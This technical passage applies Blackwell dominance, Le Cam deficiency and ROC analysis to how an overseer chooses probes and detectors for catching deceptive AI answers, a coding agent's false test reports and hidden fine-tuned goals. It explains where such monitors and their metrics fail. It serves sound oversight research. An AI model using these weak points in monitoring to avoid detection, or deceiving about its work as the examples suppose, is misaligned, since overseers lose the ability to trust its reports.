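If Q is a garbling of P, its three rates must lie on a straight line when plotted against P's. The measured rates do not, although the true ones do, so the linear program returns that P does not dominate Q. With two states there is often more room for error, since any two points lie on a line. Signal 2, for example, would still be a garbling of signal 1 after a small error in any of its rates. But with more states than readings, as here, almost any error breaks the relation. *Le Cam Distortion* (2025) calls the exact condition "brittle" for this reason and recommends an approximate one.

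### Deficiency

The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced the approximate version in 1964. The deficiency of P relative to Q measures how far P falls short of being able to imitate Q:

δ(P, Q) = min over M of [ max over θ of ½ Σ |(PM)(θ, y) − Q(θ, y)| ]

The sum runs over the readings y of Q. Half of it is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. We score each garbling of P by the state in which it is furthest from Q, and the deficiency is the lowest such score. It is zero exactly when P dominates Q. In the example with the measurement error it is 0.005, which correctly indicates that the failure of dominance hardly matters.

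By Le Cam's randomization criterion, the deficiency δ(P, Q) is at most ε exactly when, in every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, an overseer with P can get within ε of the best expected payoff with Q. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) states this as an equality that also covers sets of signals, where the deficiency equals the largest possible shortfall in expected payoff from having P instead of Q. If payoffs span ten points instead of one, the limit on the shortfall is ten times as large.

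One direction follows from the imitation argument used for Blackwell's theorem. The simulated readings of Q now differ from real ones by at most ε in total variation in each state, so the expected payoff differs by at most ε. In the other direction, if no garbling of P comes within ε of Q, then in some decision problem the best expected payoff with P is more than ε below the best with Q. *Le Cam meets LeCun* proves this using a zero-sum game, much as Börgers proves Blackwell's theorem.

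Signals 1 and 3, which Blackwell's order cannot rank, show what deficiency adds.

| | Closest imitation | Deficiency | A decision that loses this much (1 point per correct call) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 in place of signal 3 | Change half of the "high" readings to "low" | 0.05 | 10% deceptive: 0.90 instead of 0.95 |
| Signal 3 in place of signal 1 | Change a third of the "low" readings to "high" | 0.233 | Two thirds deceptive: 0.667 instead of 0.90 |

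Signal 1 is much less risky for an overseer who has to choose one signal before knowing what decision it will be used for. But an overseer who already knows that 10% of answers are deceptive, and that both kinds of error are equally bad, should still choose signal 3.

Akdemir (2026), in *Approximate Computation via Decision-Theoretic Simulability*, writes out the linear program that computes deficiency. It has the entries of M as unknowns, together with a number u(θ, y) for each state and reading of Q, and a single number t. The program minimises t subject to these constraints:

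- Every M(x, y) is at least zero, and each row of M sums to one.
- Every u(θ, y) is at least (PM)(θ, y) − Q(θ, y), and also at least Q(θ, y) − (PM)(θ, y).
- For every state θ, half the sum of u(θ, y) over y is at most t.

The absolute difference is not linear, so the second constraint requires u to be at least as large as it. The smallest possible t is the deficiency. With three states and 20 readings per signal, the problem has 461 unknowns, which is small for an ordinary solver. The deficiency along a chain is at most the sum of the deficiencies at each step. If A falls short of B by 0.02 and B falls short of C by 0.03, then A falls short of C by at most 0.05.

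One example in Akdemir's paper is small enough to work by hand. A clean signal reveals a binary state without error, and a noisy signal is a copy flipped with probability a, where a is at most 1/2. Flipping the clean signal with probability a reproduces the noisy one exactly, but the noisy signal has a deficiency of a relative to the clean one. Taking the noisy reading at face value gives an error of a in both states. No other use of it has a lower average error when the states are equally likely, and the worst error can't be smaller than the average. Relative to a perfect detector, signal 1 therefore has a deficiency of 0.1 and signal 2 has a deficiency of 0.26.

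In the other example, the state consists of two bits, u and v, and the representation keeps only u. For an overseer, u could be whether a statement is false, and v whether the model represents it as false. The representation is perfect for any decision that depends on u alone, but its deficiency relative to the full pair is 1/2. For a fixed u, any imitation of the pair built from the representation has the same distribution whether v is 0 or 1. The two target distributions are a total variation distance of 1 apart, so the imitation must be at least 1/2 away from one of them. Guessing v at random achieves exactly 1/2. Perfect performance on one task therefore puts no useful limit on the loss in others.

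### What exact reconstruction guarantees

An overseer cannot list every state that might matter in future, so it would help to have features that serve any later task. *Le Cam meets LeCun* calls such features generic. Here, an encoder turns each activation into features, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them. Let r be the probability that the activation rebuilt by the best possible decoder differs from the original.

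Van Rooyen and Williamson prove that an overseer who uses the features instead of the activations loses at most r in any task, whatever the state, actions and payoffs, provided that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the activations occur with the same frequencies. (Their bound is 2r because they allow losses from −1 to 1.) To see why, suppose the overseer decodes the features and treats the result as the real activation. With probability 1 − r the result is correct, so the overseer takes the same action as with the real activation. Otherwise, the overseer loses at most one point.

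The limit cannot be any lower, because naming the exact activation is a task. An overseer would always succeed at it with the activation but would fail with probability r with the features. Reproducing their own input is thus the hardest task for any set of features. The theorem also covers features built in stages, since the total reconstruction error is at most the sum of the stages' errors.

A representation can fail this test and still be excellent for a particular purpose. If someone measures a quantity ten times with normally distributed errors, the average keeps all the information the measurements contain about the quantity, although nobody could reconstruct the individual measurements from it. Even when the state of interest is fixed, the features an overseer needs can depend on the payoffs. A single yes-or-no reading may be enough if all errors are equally bad, but inadequate if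 one kind of error becomes worse than the others.

The theorem gives almost no practical guarantee for real activations. An SAE's output will almost never match a vector of real numbers in every digit, so r is close to 1 however good the SAE looks. The theorem assumes finitely many possible values, and van Rooyen and Williamson acknowledge that exact reconstruction ignores how similar two values might be. Researchers instead measure how close the reconstruction is to the original activation.

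### Why variance explained gives no such guarantee

The usual score for SAEs and NLAs is the fraction of variance explained. If h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, then

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for their NLAs, compared with about 0.3 to 0.4 before the main stage of training.

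A score of exactly 1 would mean that r is zero, but even a score of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the features keep the information needed for a particular decision. For example, an activation might consist of two independent numbers. The first has a variance of 99 and is unrelated to deception. The second is +1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones, which are equally common, so its variance is 1. An overseer who reads features that keep only the first number can only guess whether an answer is deceptive, even though those features explain 99% of the variance, while features that keep only the second number reveal the answer perfectly and explain 1%.

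Something close to this happens in real models. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied unusually large values that appear in a few dimensions of a model's activations in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The total score therefore understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890. The problem was much smaller in some published SAEs, such as Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for Google's open models, where the score understated the error by a factor of about two.

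Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. This cut the error in the remaining directions by about 34% for Qwen and by 1% to 5% for the other models they tested. Reporting the score without the dominant direction is clearly better, but that score still averages over thousands of other directions, and the one that distinguishes lies from mistakes may have very little variance.

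Variance explained can also understate how useful a description is. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that text can separate groups of activations that squared error does not distinguish. For example, an activation might be a single number that is 1 or −1 with equal probability for deceptive answers. For honest answers, it might be 0 three quarters of the time, and 2 or −2 one eighth of the time each. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A description that gave only the group would show exactly whether an answer was deceptive, but the best reconstruction from it would always be 0, so it would explain none of the variance. Lek and colleagues therefore trained the describing model against the whole distribution of activations that fit a description, rather than a single best guess.

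A good score also doesn't establish that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. One common type explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features, while another type recovered 99.9% of them. An SAE with the wrong features might still preserve the information a decision needs, so this failure is different from losing information. It matters most to people who read features one at a time. Readers of text have a similar problem, since *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that reconstruction can depend on the wording of false statements.

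An overseer can get a guarantee from squared error only with a further assumption, for example that nearby activations always imply nearly the same probability of deception. Akdemir makes this point about training objectives in general. Low reconstruction loss does not guarantee low deficiency without an inequality connecting the two and a limit on the sampling error.

### Training and estimating with deficiency

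Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts draws from another, does come with such an inequality. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues, 2018) defines a version of deficiency that uses KL divergence in place of total variation and averages over a fixed prior. If this deficiency is at most ε bits, the extra loss under that prior is at most √(ε ln 2 / 2) times the largest possible loss. For example, when losses lie between 0 and 1, a deficiency of 0.01 bits limits the extra loss to about 0.06.

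*The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2018) turns a related quantity into a training method. An encoder compresses an input, and a decoder predicts a label from the compressed version. Training penalises wrong predictions and penalises the encoder for retaining information about the input. An earlier method, the variational information bottleneck, is almost the same, but it averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the decoder gives the correct label across several random compressions of an input. The newer method averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. With one compression per input, the two methods are identical.

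On images of handwritten digits, using 12 compressions instead of one saved about 50 bits of information about the input without losing information about the label, and accuracy hardly changed. On digits with added noise, blur and similar corruption, variants of the method made 6% to 15% fewer errors than the earlier method. On corrupted colour photographs, they made between 3% fewer errors and slightly more.

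Despite its name, the method minimises a different quantity from Le Cam's deficiency. Its version measures how well the decoder could predict the label if the encoder were free to choose what the decoder receives. In an example adapted from the paper, one detector reveals the state five times in six and is otherwise blank, and a second detector blanks out a further fifth of the first one's readings. If the states are equally likely, an overseer would be right 92% of the time with the first detector and 83% with the second. The second has a Le Cam deficiency of 1/12 relative to the first, but its deficiency by the method's measure is zero, because a reading from either detector means the same thing when it appears. The method is best understood as an early attempt to learn compact features for one label, not as a test of whether one representation can replace another.

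Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, came closer to such a test. They compared embedding models, which convert texts or molecules into vectors. Most pairs of these models are incomparable in Blackwell's sense, and they call estimating deficiency from samples "notably challenging". They instead trained a model to predict one embedding from another and measured how much knowing the first reduced uncertainty about the second. Each embedding model's score was its median success at predicting the others. The method used no task labels, yet across 34 text models its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by average performance on 56 tasks.

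This is a good way to decide which models to try first. It is weaker evidence for an overseer, because the score rewards information that many other models share and the benchmark averages over ordinary tasks. An embedding that ranked near the top could still lack a rare sign of deception. Darrin and colleagues also say the method depends on having enough different models to compare.

The most basic obstacle for activations is the size of the table. If an activation has 1,000 numbers and the overseer records only whether each is high or low, there are 2^1000 possible readings. If the overseer records the numbers more finely, every sampled activation would be unique and so appear in only one state. A table built directly from the sample would then make the activations look like a perfect detector, even if they were pure noise.

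When the target is simple, the overseer can avoid the table by training an imitation. For example, to test whether activations can replace a monitor with three possible verdicts, the overseer could train a network to reproduce the monitor's verdicts from the activations. The network's error on new cases, measured separately for each state, gives an upper estimate of the deficiency. A large error could mean either that the activations lack the information or that the training failed. Imitating a full activation from a simpler signal is much harder, because the overseer would have to compare two distributions over thousands of dimensions. Akdemir lists problems that remain open even when a good imitation exists, including how to correct for selecting the best of many imitations and how to cover every state.

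The comparison is most dependable when it uses the linear program on signals that each have only a few readings, but even then it takes a lot of labelled data. With ten equally common readings and 500 cases per state, each estimated row of a table is typically off by about 0.05 in total variation, and the errors in the two tables can add up. Reducing the error in each row to 0.01 takes about 14,000 cases per state, which may be hard to find when one of the states is deliberate deception.

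## Comparing two detectors for one yes-or-no decision

When the state has only two values, the overseer can compare two curves instead of searching for a matrix. Suppose the overseer wants to flag the coding agent's bad reports, which contain a false claim about a test, and let the harmless ones through. A detector gives each report a score, and the overseer flags every report that scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad reports but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of bad reports caught against the share of harmless reports wrongly flagged, over all thresholds.

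With two states, one detector Blackwell-dominates another exactly when its best achievable ROC curve lies on or above the other's at every false-alarm rate.

### The best achievable curve

Moving a threshold along a raw score does not always give the best curve, because the highest-scoring cases are not always the most suspicious. For example, a probe might give its highest scores to reports that mention lying, whether or not the reports are honest.

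| Reading | Probability in a bad case | Probability in a harmless case | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/7 |

Flagging only "high" readings flags 20% of bad cases and 20% of harmless ones, which is no better than flagging at random. Flagging only "medium" readings catches 70% of bad cases with 10% false alarms. The overseer traces the best curve by adding readings in descending order of likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a reading in a bad case divided by its probability in a harmless one. This order gives the most catches per false alarm. The curve passes through 70% caught at 10% false alarms and, once "high" readings are added, 90% caught at 30%.

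An overseer can reach the points in between by randomizing. For example, flagging every "medium" reading and a random half of the "high" readings catches 80% of bad cases with 20% false alarms. The best curve is therefore made of straight segments whose slopes are the likelihood ratios, so it gets flatter from left to right.

One half of the equivalence follows from Blackwell's theorem. If P dominates Q, an overseer with P can match every decision rule available with Q. When the only choice is whether to flag, each rule amounts to a pair of error rates, so P's curve can't fall below Q's. In *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) describe P as dominating Q when, for every test based on Q, some test based on P has both error rates at least as low.

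The other half is less obvious, because the curve covers only two actions and Blackwell's order covers any number. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*, closes the gap by splitting larger decisions into yes-or-no ones. For example, suppose the overseer can accept a report, review it or block it, at these costs:

| Action | Cost if the report is bad | Cost if it is harmless | Expected cost when the probability of "bad" is p |
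|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Review | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2p |
| Block | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p |

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when p is below 12.5%, blocking has the lowest above 50%, and reviewing has the lowest in between. The overseer can reach the same choice in two yes-or-no steps. Moving from "accept" to "review" reduces the loss by 7 on a bad report and increases it by 1 on a harmless one. Moving from "review" to "block" reduces the loss by another 3 on a bad report and increases it by another 3 on a harmless one. The total change in loss compared with accepting everything is the sum of the changes from the two steps, so a detector that does at least as well in every yes-or-no decision also does at least as well here. Börgers proves that every decision with finitely many actions about a two-valued state can be split into yes-or-no decisions in this way.

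The curve determines how well a detector can do in each yes-or-no decision. For given costs and a given base rate, points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line, and the overseer wants the point on the curve with the lowest expected cost. Raising the curve can only lower that cost. If P's curve dips below Q's anywhere, some straight line passes above all of P's curve but below a point on Q's, because P's curve never gets steeper. Q is the better choice at the cost ratio given by that line's slope.

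### A probe's curve is a lower bound for the representation

The overseer usually measures a probe's curve, but dominance between representations depends on the best curve that any reader could get from each. Hsu and Lieli (2021), in *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices*, give the standard result connecting the two. If X is the activation and p(X) is the true probability that a case is bad given X, then the curve from p(X) lies on or above the curve from any other score computed from X, including a probe's.

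A probe's curve gives a lower bound on the usable evidence in the activation, so a low curve could mean either a poor activation or a poor probe. If a probe on layer 20 dominates a probe on layer 10, the overseer should prefer the layer-20 probe. But a better probe on layer 10 might reverse the result, so the comparison doesn't show that layer 20 itself dominates layer 10.

This bound applies to the probe's true curve. A curve measured on the probe's own training cases may lie higher, and its error bars may be far too narrow. In simulations, Hsu and Lieli fitted a logistic regression, a common type of probe, to 500 cases and evaluated it on the same cases. At one threshold, nominal 90% intervals that ignored the fitting step contained the true catch rate in only 53% of simulations. Their correction raised this to 86%. Evaluating on fresh cases makes the usual intervals valid but leaves fewer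 cases for training.

### Two detectors whose curves cross

Detector A catches 60% of bad cases with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detector B catches 95% with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Each has only two readings, so its ROC curve is two straight lines that meet at its operating point. Neither detector dominates the other, because A's curve is higher at a false-alarm rate of 1% (60% against under 5%) and B's is higher at 20% (95% against about 68%).

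Let π be the base rate of bad cases, m the cost of a miss, c the cost of a false alarm, t the share of bad cases caught and f the false-alarm rate. The expected cost per case is

π · m · (1 − t) + (1 − π) · c · f.

Suppose one case in 1,000 is bad, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and a miss does m units. The expected harm per case from acting on A is then 0.001 × 0.40 × m from misses plus 0.999 × 0.01 from false alarms, or 0.0004m + 0.00999. For B, it is 0.00005m + 0.1998.

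| Policy | Cost per case if a miss costs 100 | Cost per case if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Flag when A does | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Flag when B does | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Flag everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a miss counts as a loss of 100, acting on A produces half the loss of never flagging, while acting on B produces twice the loss. An overseer with only B should ignore it in that case. If a miss counts as a loss of 1,000, B is clearly better than A.

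To find where the ranking flips, set the two costs equal. B is better than A when

m / c > [(1 − π) / π] × [(f_B − f_A) / (t_B − t_A)] = 999 × 0.19 / 0.35 ≈ 542.

The first factor is the number of harmless cases for each bad one, and the second is how many percentage points B adds to the false alarm rate for each point it adds to the share of bad cases caught. The same rule covers flagging nothing (t = f = 0) and flagging everything (t = f = 1). The overseer should flag nothing if a miss is less than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm, use A if it is between 17 and 542 times as bad, use B up to about 16,000 times, and flag everything beyond that. The switch from A to B would come at about 54 times if 1% of cases were bad, and at about 5 times if 10% were.

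B is useless when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, because its flags leave the probability that a case is bad too low to act on. Hsu and Lieli derive the rule that the overseer should flag a case when that probability exceeds c / (c + m), which here is 1/101, or just under 1%. A flag from A raises the probability from 0.1% to 5.7%, so it is worth acting on. A flag from B raises it only to 0.47%, because about 210 of every 211 cases that B flags are harmless.

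How often a detector is right is a poor guide to how useful it is. An overseer who acts on A is right about 99% of the time, compared with 80% for B, but B leads to a much smaller expected loss when each miss counts as a loss of 1,000. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, prove a more general version of this point for choices between two options. Compared with another signal, one signal can make a person's choices less random and make the person more confident of being right, yet give a lower expected payoff. This can happen because randomness and confidence depend on which option is better in each state, while the payoff also depends on how much better it is.

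### What the area under the curve leaves out

Researchers often summarize a detector by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), usually interpreted as the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one (Sameni, 2026, *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*). If ties count as half, a detector with a single operating point has an AUC of (1 + t − f) / 2, which is 0.795 for A and 0.875 for B. Choosing by AUC would therefore select B, which is the wrong choice whenever a miss does less harm than 542 false alarms.

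The area under each curve gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. A's curve is higher up to a rate of about 14%, and B's is higher over the remaining 86%. With a base rate of one in 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 14% means about 140 false alarms for every bad case, whether or not the detector catches it. An overseer who can't handle that many should compare only the left end of the curves, for instance by taking the area up to the highest false-alarm rate it would tolerate.

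Area can still rule out dominance. A dominating detector always has at least as large an area as the other, so A, which has the smaller area, does not dominate B, but the areas alone are not enough to show whether B dominates A.

The area also does not reflect the base rate, which is how common bad cases are. Sameni shows that the ROC curve does not depend on it, whereas precision, the share of flagged cases that are bad, does. This makes the curve suitable for testing dominance, which does not depend on the base rate either. It also means that an overseer can't choose between two incomparable detectors from their curves alone.

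Sameni warns that a detector with a dominating curve may still have lower accuracy at particular thresholds. For example, if one probe's scores are exactly half of another's, their curves are identical, but flagging scores above 0.5 could give very different accuracies. Accuracy is one of the payoffs Blackwell's theorem covers, so the dominating detector is at least as accurate if the overseer picks the best threshold for each. Sameni also notes that a detector can dominate on the whole population and do worse on part of it, so an overseer who cares especially about one kind of conversation needs a separate curve for it.

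### Checking every cost ratio

An overseer who doesn't know how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm can compare the detectors under many weightings of the two errors and see whether one always does at least as well as the other. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, using a family of payoffs called V-shaped scoring rules.

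A scoring rule scores a stated probability according to what turns out to be true. It is proper if stating one's real belief gives the highest expected score. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) recounts Schervish's 1989 result that, for a two-valued state, any proper rule is equivalent to a collection of yes-or-no decisions with different cost thresholds. A V-shaped rule contains only one such decision. If p is the overseer's belief and v is the threshold at which it switches actions, the best expected loss is −|p − v| in the notation of *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026). The corresponding payoff, plotted against p, is a V with its tip at v.

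*U-Calibration* (2023) reports that every bounded scoring rule for a two-valued outcome is a positive mixture of V-shaped ones, plus possibly a linear term that does not affect comparisons between signals. Checking every v between 0 and 1 is therefore enough to establish Blackwell dominance for any number of actions when the state has two values, but not when it has three or more.

Guo and colleagues applied the check to five image models that predict heart problems from chest X-rays, using blood tests as the ground truth. The models performed similarly overall, with areas of 0.76 to 0.78 for the four whose figures they list first. They measured how much each model added to radiologists' reports on about 12,000 held-out images, varying v in steps of 0.01. VisionTransformer added the most at every step, and Inception v3 added the least. They concluded that VisionTransformer was the most informative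 of the five in Blackwell's sense. Strictly, this ranks each model in combination with the reports, and only at the thresholds they tried.

An evenly spaced grid of thresholds can give the wrong answer when bad cases are rare. If a miss is 542 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/543, or about 0.0018, which is below the grid's first step of 0.01. With one bad case in 1,000, A would do better than B at the first five steps and tie with it at the other 94, where neither detector is worth using. The overseer would wrongly conclude that A dominates B. The grid skips every threshold at which a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and for serious misbehaviour those may include all the thresholds of interest.

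Dominance does not depend on the base rate, so the overseer can easily fix this by weighting the test cases to make bad and harmless ones count equally. This moves the flip to a threshold of about 0.65. The same grid would then show B ahead from 0.06 to 0.64 and A ahead from 0.65 to 0.98.

When each detector has only a few possible readings, the overseer doesn't need the grid, because Börgers proves that it is enough to check the thresholds equal to the beliefs that the supposedly better detector can produce. With equal base rates, A's readings produce beliefs of 0.98 and 0.29. B does better at a threshold of 0.29, so A does not dominate. B's readings produce beliefs of 0.83 and 0.06, and A does better at 0.83, so B does not dominate either.

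The Brier score, a single-number score based on the squared error of a stated probability, gives equal weight to every decision threshold between 0 and 1. With one bad case in 1,000, A improves the expected Brier score over nine times as much as B does. With equal base rates, B improves it about 40% more than A does. The ranking reverses because the change in base rate moves the thresholds at which each detector is useful. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) makes the related point that two sets of judgments with identical resolution, a component of the Brier score, can favour opposite decisions at different thresholds.

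### Testing dominance on a limited number of cases

Measured curves contain sampling error, so one may lie above another by chance. In the study of human calibration, 300 participants judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, before and after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers adjusted the judgments for over- or underconfidence and plotted them in a form equivalent to Börgers's check. The later judgments were better at every point, "but only barely", and the researchers call the comparison descriptive because they did not test whether chance could explain the difference.

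Hsu and Lieli provide a formal test of the null hypothesis that detector 1's curve lies on or above detector 2's at every false-alarm rate. At each rate, they take the amount by which detector 2's measured curve exceeds detector 1's and divide it by its standard error. The test statistic is the largest of these values, scaled for sample size. To find out how large a value chance would produce, they give the cases random weights, recompute both curves, and repeat this many times. They reject the null hypothesis if the test statistic exceeds the critical value from these repetitions.

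Failing to reject dominance is only weak evidence for it, because with very few cases almost any pair of detectors would pass. An overseer who wants positive evidence needs the lower confidence limit for detector 1's advantage to stay above zero. At a false-alarm rate of 100%, every best curve reaches 100% caught, so no detector can have an advantage. At a rate of 0%, a detector catches bad cases only if some of its readings never occur in harmless ones, so two detectors without such readings also tie. The overseer therefore has to choose in advance a range of false-alarm rates that excludes the points where the curves must meet.

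The method also becomes unreliable near the ends of the curve. Hsu and Lieli's guarantees cover only the part where the likelihood ratio stays within fixed limits, which in their illustration runs from a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% to 89%. An overseer who can tolerate only 0.1% false alarms would be working outside that range.

At such a low rate, the test set may contain almost no false alarms to count. The usual standard error for a false-alarm rate f measured on n harmless cases is √(f(1 − f)/n). For a true rate of 0.1%, this gives:

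| Harmless cases in the test set | Expected false alarms | Chance of seeing none | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically zero | 0.010 |

With 1,000 harmless cases, the standard error of a 0.1% false-alarm rate is as large as the rate itself. Even if the overseer sees no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level, the overseer would need about 23,500 harmless cases for each detector, assuming separate test sets. Harmless cases are usually easy to collect, but someone has to check that they are harmless. If one in 1,000 cases in the harmless set were actually bad, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

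### Many readings of the same state

Detectors that Blackwell's order cannot rank on one reading may become ranked when the overseer has many. Signal 1 from the running example is right 90% of the time. Compare it with a signal that reveals the state with certainty half the time and is otherwise blank. Neither dominates on a single reading. If the two states are equally likely and the overseer makes the best use of several independent readings, the chance of a wrong call is:

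| Independent readings | Signal 1 | Certain or blank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.089% | 0.049% |
| 20 | 0.0004% | 0.00005% |

The certain-or-blank signal fails only if every reading is blank, and the probability of that halves with each extra reading. In the long run, each extra reading multiplies the error from signal 1 by about 0.6, which is a slower decline. This table covers one decision, but Mu and colleagues show that with enough readings the certain-or-blank signal is at least as good for every decision.

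They also identify when this happens in general. For a two-valued state, they define the Rényi divergence of order t as

R_t = [1 / (t − 1)] · log Σ P₁(s)^t · P₀(s)^(1 − t),

where the sum runs over the readings s, and P₁(s) and P₀(s) are the probabilities of s in the two states. At t = 1 they use the limit of this formula, which is the average log-likelihood ratio in state 1. As t grows, the divergence gives more weight to the readings with the strongest evidence for state 1, and in the limit it depends only on the strongest. Swapping P₁ and P₀ gives the corresponding measure for state 0. Apart from borderline cases, and provided that likelihood ratios are bounded, P dominates Q for all large enough samples exactly when P has the higher divergence at every order t > 0 in both directions.

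The proof relies on log-likelihood ratios adding up across independent readings. With many readings, the total is almost always close to its expected value, so the signals differ mainly in how often the total is unusually misleading or strong. The Rényi divergences determine how quickly these rare totals become less likely as the number of readings grows.

Neither detector A nor detector B is better for every overseer, however many readings the overseer collects. A flag from A is 60 times as likely in a bad case as in a harmless one, compared with 4.75 times for B, so A gives stronger evidence of guilt. The absence of a flag from B is 16 times as likely in a harmless case as in a bad one, compared with about 2.5 times for A, so B gives stronger evidence of innocence. There will always be some overseers who need stronger evidence of guilt than B can provide, and others who need B's stronger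 evidence of innocence.

Detectors A and B can still be comparable if one takes more readings than the other. By Mu and colleagues' formula, a large batch of readings from A dominates a batch from B if it has a little over three times as many readings, while B needs about 2.6 times as many to dominate A. This could help an overseer choose between them if one is much cheaper to run.

Dominance may require an impractical number of readings. Mu and colleagues prove that 8b²/η³ readings are enough, where b is the largest log-likelihood ratio in either direction and η, which is less than 1, measures how clearly the divergences differ. If no likelihood ratio exceeds 9 and η is 0.1, the bound is about 39,000 readings, though they say it is far from tight. Dominance can also disappear as readings are added. In one of their examples, P dominates Q with two readings each but not with three.

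The theorem requires readings to be independent given the state, meaning that once the state is fixed, one reading tells you nothing more about the next. Readings from a single conversation are unlikely to meet this condition, even if there are thousands of them, because the tokens share a topic, a user and a set of instructions, and the model computes each activation partly from earlier positions. If a probe wrongly flags a spy story as deception at one token, it will probably do the same at the next. If the readings have a correlation of 0.1 given the state, averaging 1,000 of them reduces random error only as much as averaging about 10 independent ones. For the same reason, counting tokens as separate test cases would exaggerate the precision of a false-alarm rate. Hsu and Lieli's test does not allow for this kind of dependence.

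Readings from separate conversations are closer to independent, but combining them helps only if they concern the same fact. Whether somebody secretly fine-tuned a model is one fact that bears on all its conversations, so an auditor can combine readings from many prompts. Those readings are still not fully independent, because they share the peculiarities of that fine-tuning, such as which hidden goal it instilled. Whether a report contains a false claim is a separate fact for each report, so readings of other reports do not strengthen the evidence about it.

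## Ranking representations that must serve several tasks

An overseer often has more than one question about the same answer. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be honest, mistaken or deceptive. An honesty probe reveals only whether it is honest, and a deception probe reveals only whether it is deceptive. The overseer earns one point for each correct reply to a yes-or-no question.

| Question | No signal | Honesty probe | Deception probe |
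|---|---|---|---|
| Is it deceptive? | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Is it honest? | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

When the honesty probe reads "not honest", mistakes and deception are equally likely, so the overseer's reply about deception is right half the time. Its accuracy over all answers is 2/3, which it could also reach by always replying "no". The deception probe is equally useless for the question about honesty, so neither probe dominates the other.

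Any single score either ties the two probes or ranks one higher, and the higher-ranked probe is worthless for one of the questions. Most natural scores tie them here. Both probes have 0.92 bits of mutual information with the state, and both average 5/6 of a point over the two questions. The choice still matters, because an overseer who picks the wrong probe for a question loses a third of a point per answer.

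### What single scores leave out

Mutual information can also rank the worse signal higher. Signal 1 is right 90% of the time, while a certain-or-blank signal might reveal the state with certainty 70% of the time and otherwise be blank. If honest and deceptive answers are equally common, the certain-or-blank signal has 0.70 bits of mutual information with the state, and signal 1 has 0.53. But an overseer who earns a point per correct call averages 0.85 points with the certain-or-blank signal and 0.90 with signal 1.

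Changing the base rate would not remove the conflict. In *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison*, Kougang-Yombi and Hązła (2024) show when a certain-or-blank signal has at least as much mutual information as a symmetric one at every base rate. If the symmetric signal has a 10% error rate, as signal 1 does, the certain-or-blank signal must be blank at most 47% of the time. To Blackwell-dominate signal 1, it must be blank at most 20% of the time, by a threshold given in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information for Linear Codes* (2024). Between 20% and 47%, it has more mutual information at every base rate, but some decisions still favour signal 1.

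Mutual information is the value of a signal in one particular decision, where the overseer states a probability and receives its logarithm as a score. That score rewards certainty heavily, whereas a simple choice between flagging and passing does not. Rauh and colleagues note that a signal that dominates another never has less mutual information, so the measure can rule out dominance but can't establish it.

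An overseer might avoid choosing among the narrow representations by using their least upper bound, if one exists. This is the least informative single representation that dominates them all. The honesty and deception probes have one, because any representation that dominates both must reveal the state exactly. Signals about a two-valued state also always have one. For detectors A and B in the previous section, the least upper bound is a detector with three readings whose ROC curve passes through both operating points.

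Bertschinger and Rauh (2013) prove in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that a least upper bound may not exist when there are three or more states. In their geometric argument, each rule for deciding when to flag, based on a given signal, is a point in a cube, with its flag rates in the three states as coordinates. The points for all such rules fill a solid body. Every face of this body is symmetric about its own centre, so no face can be a triangle.

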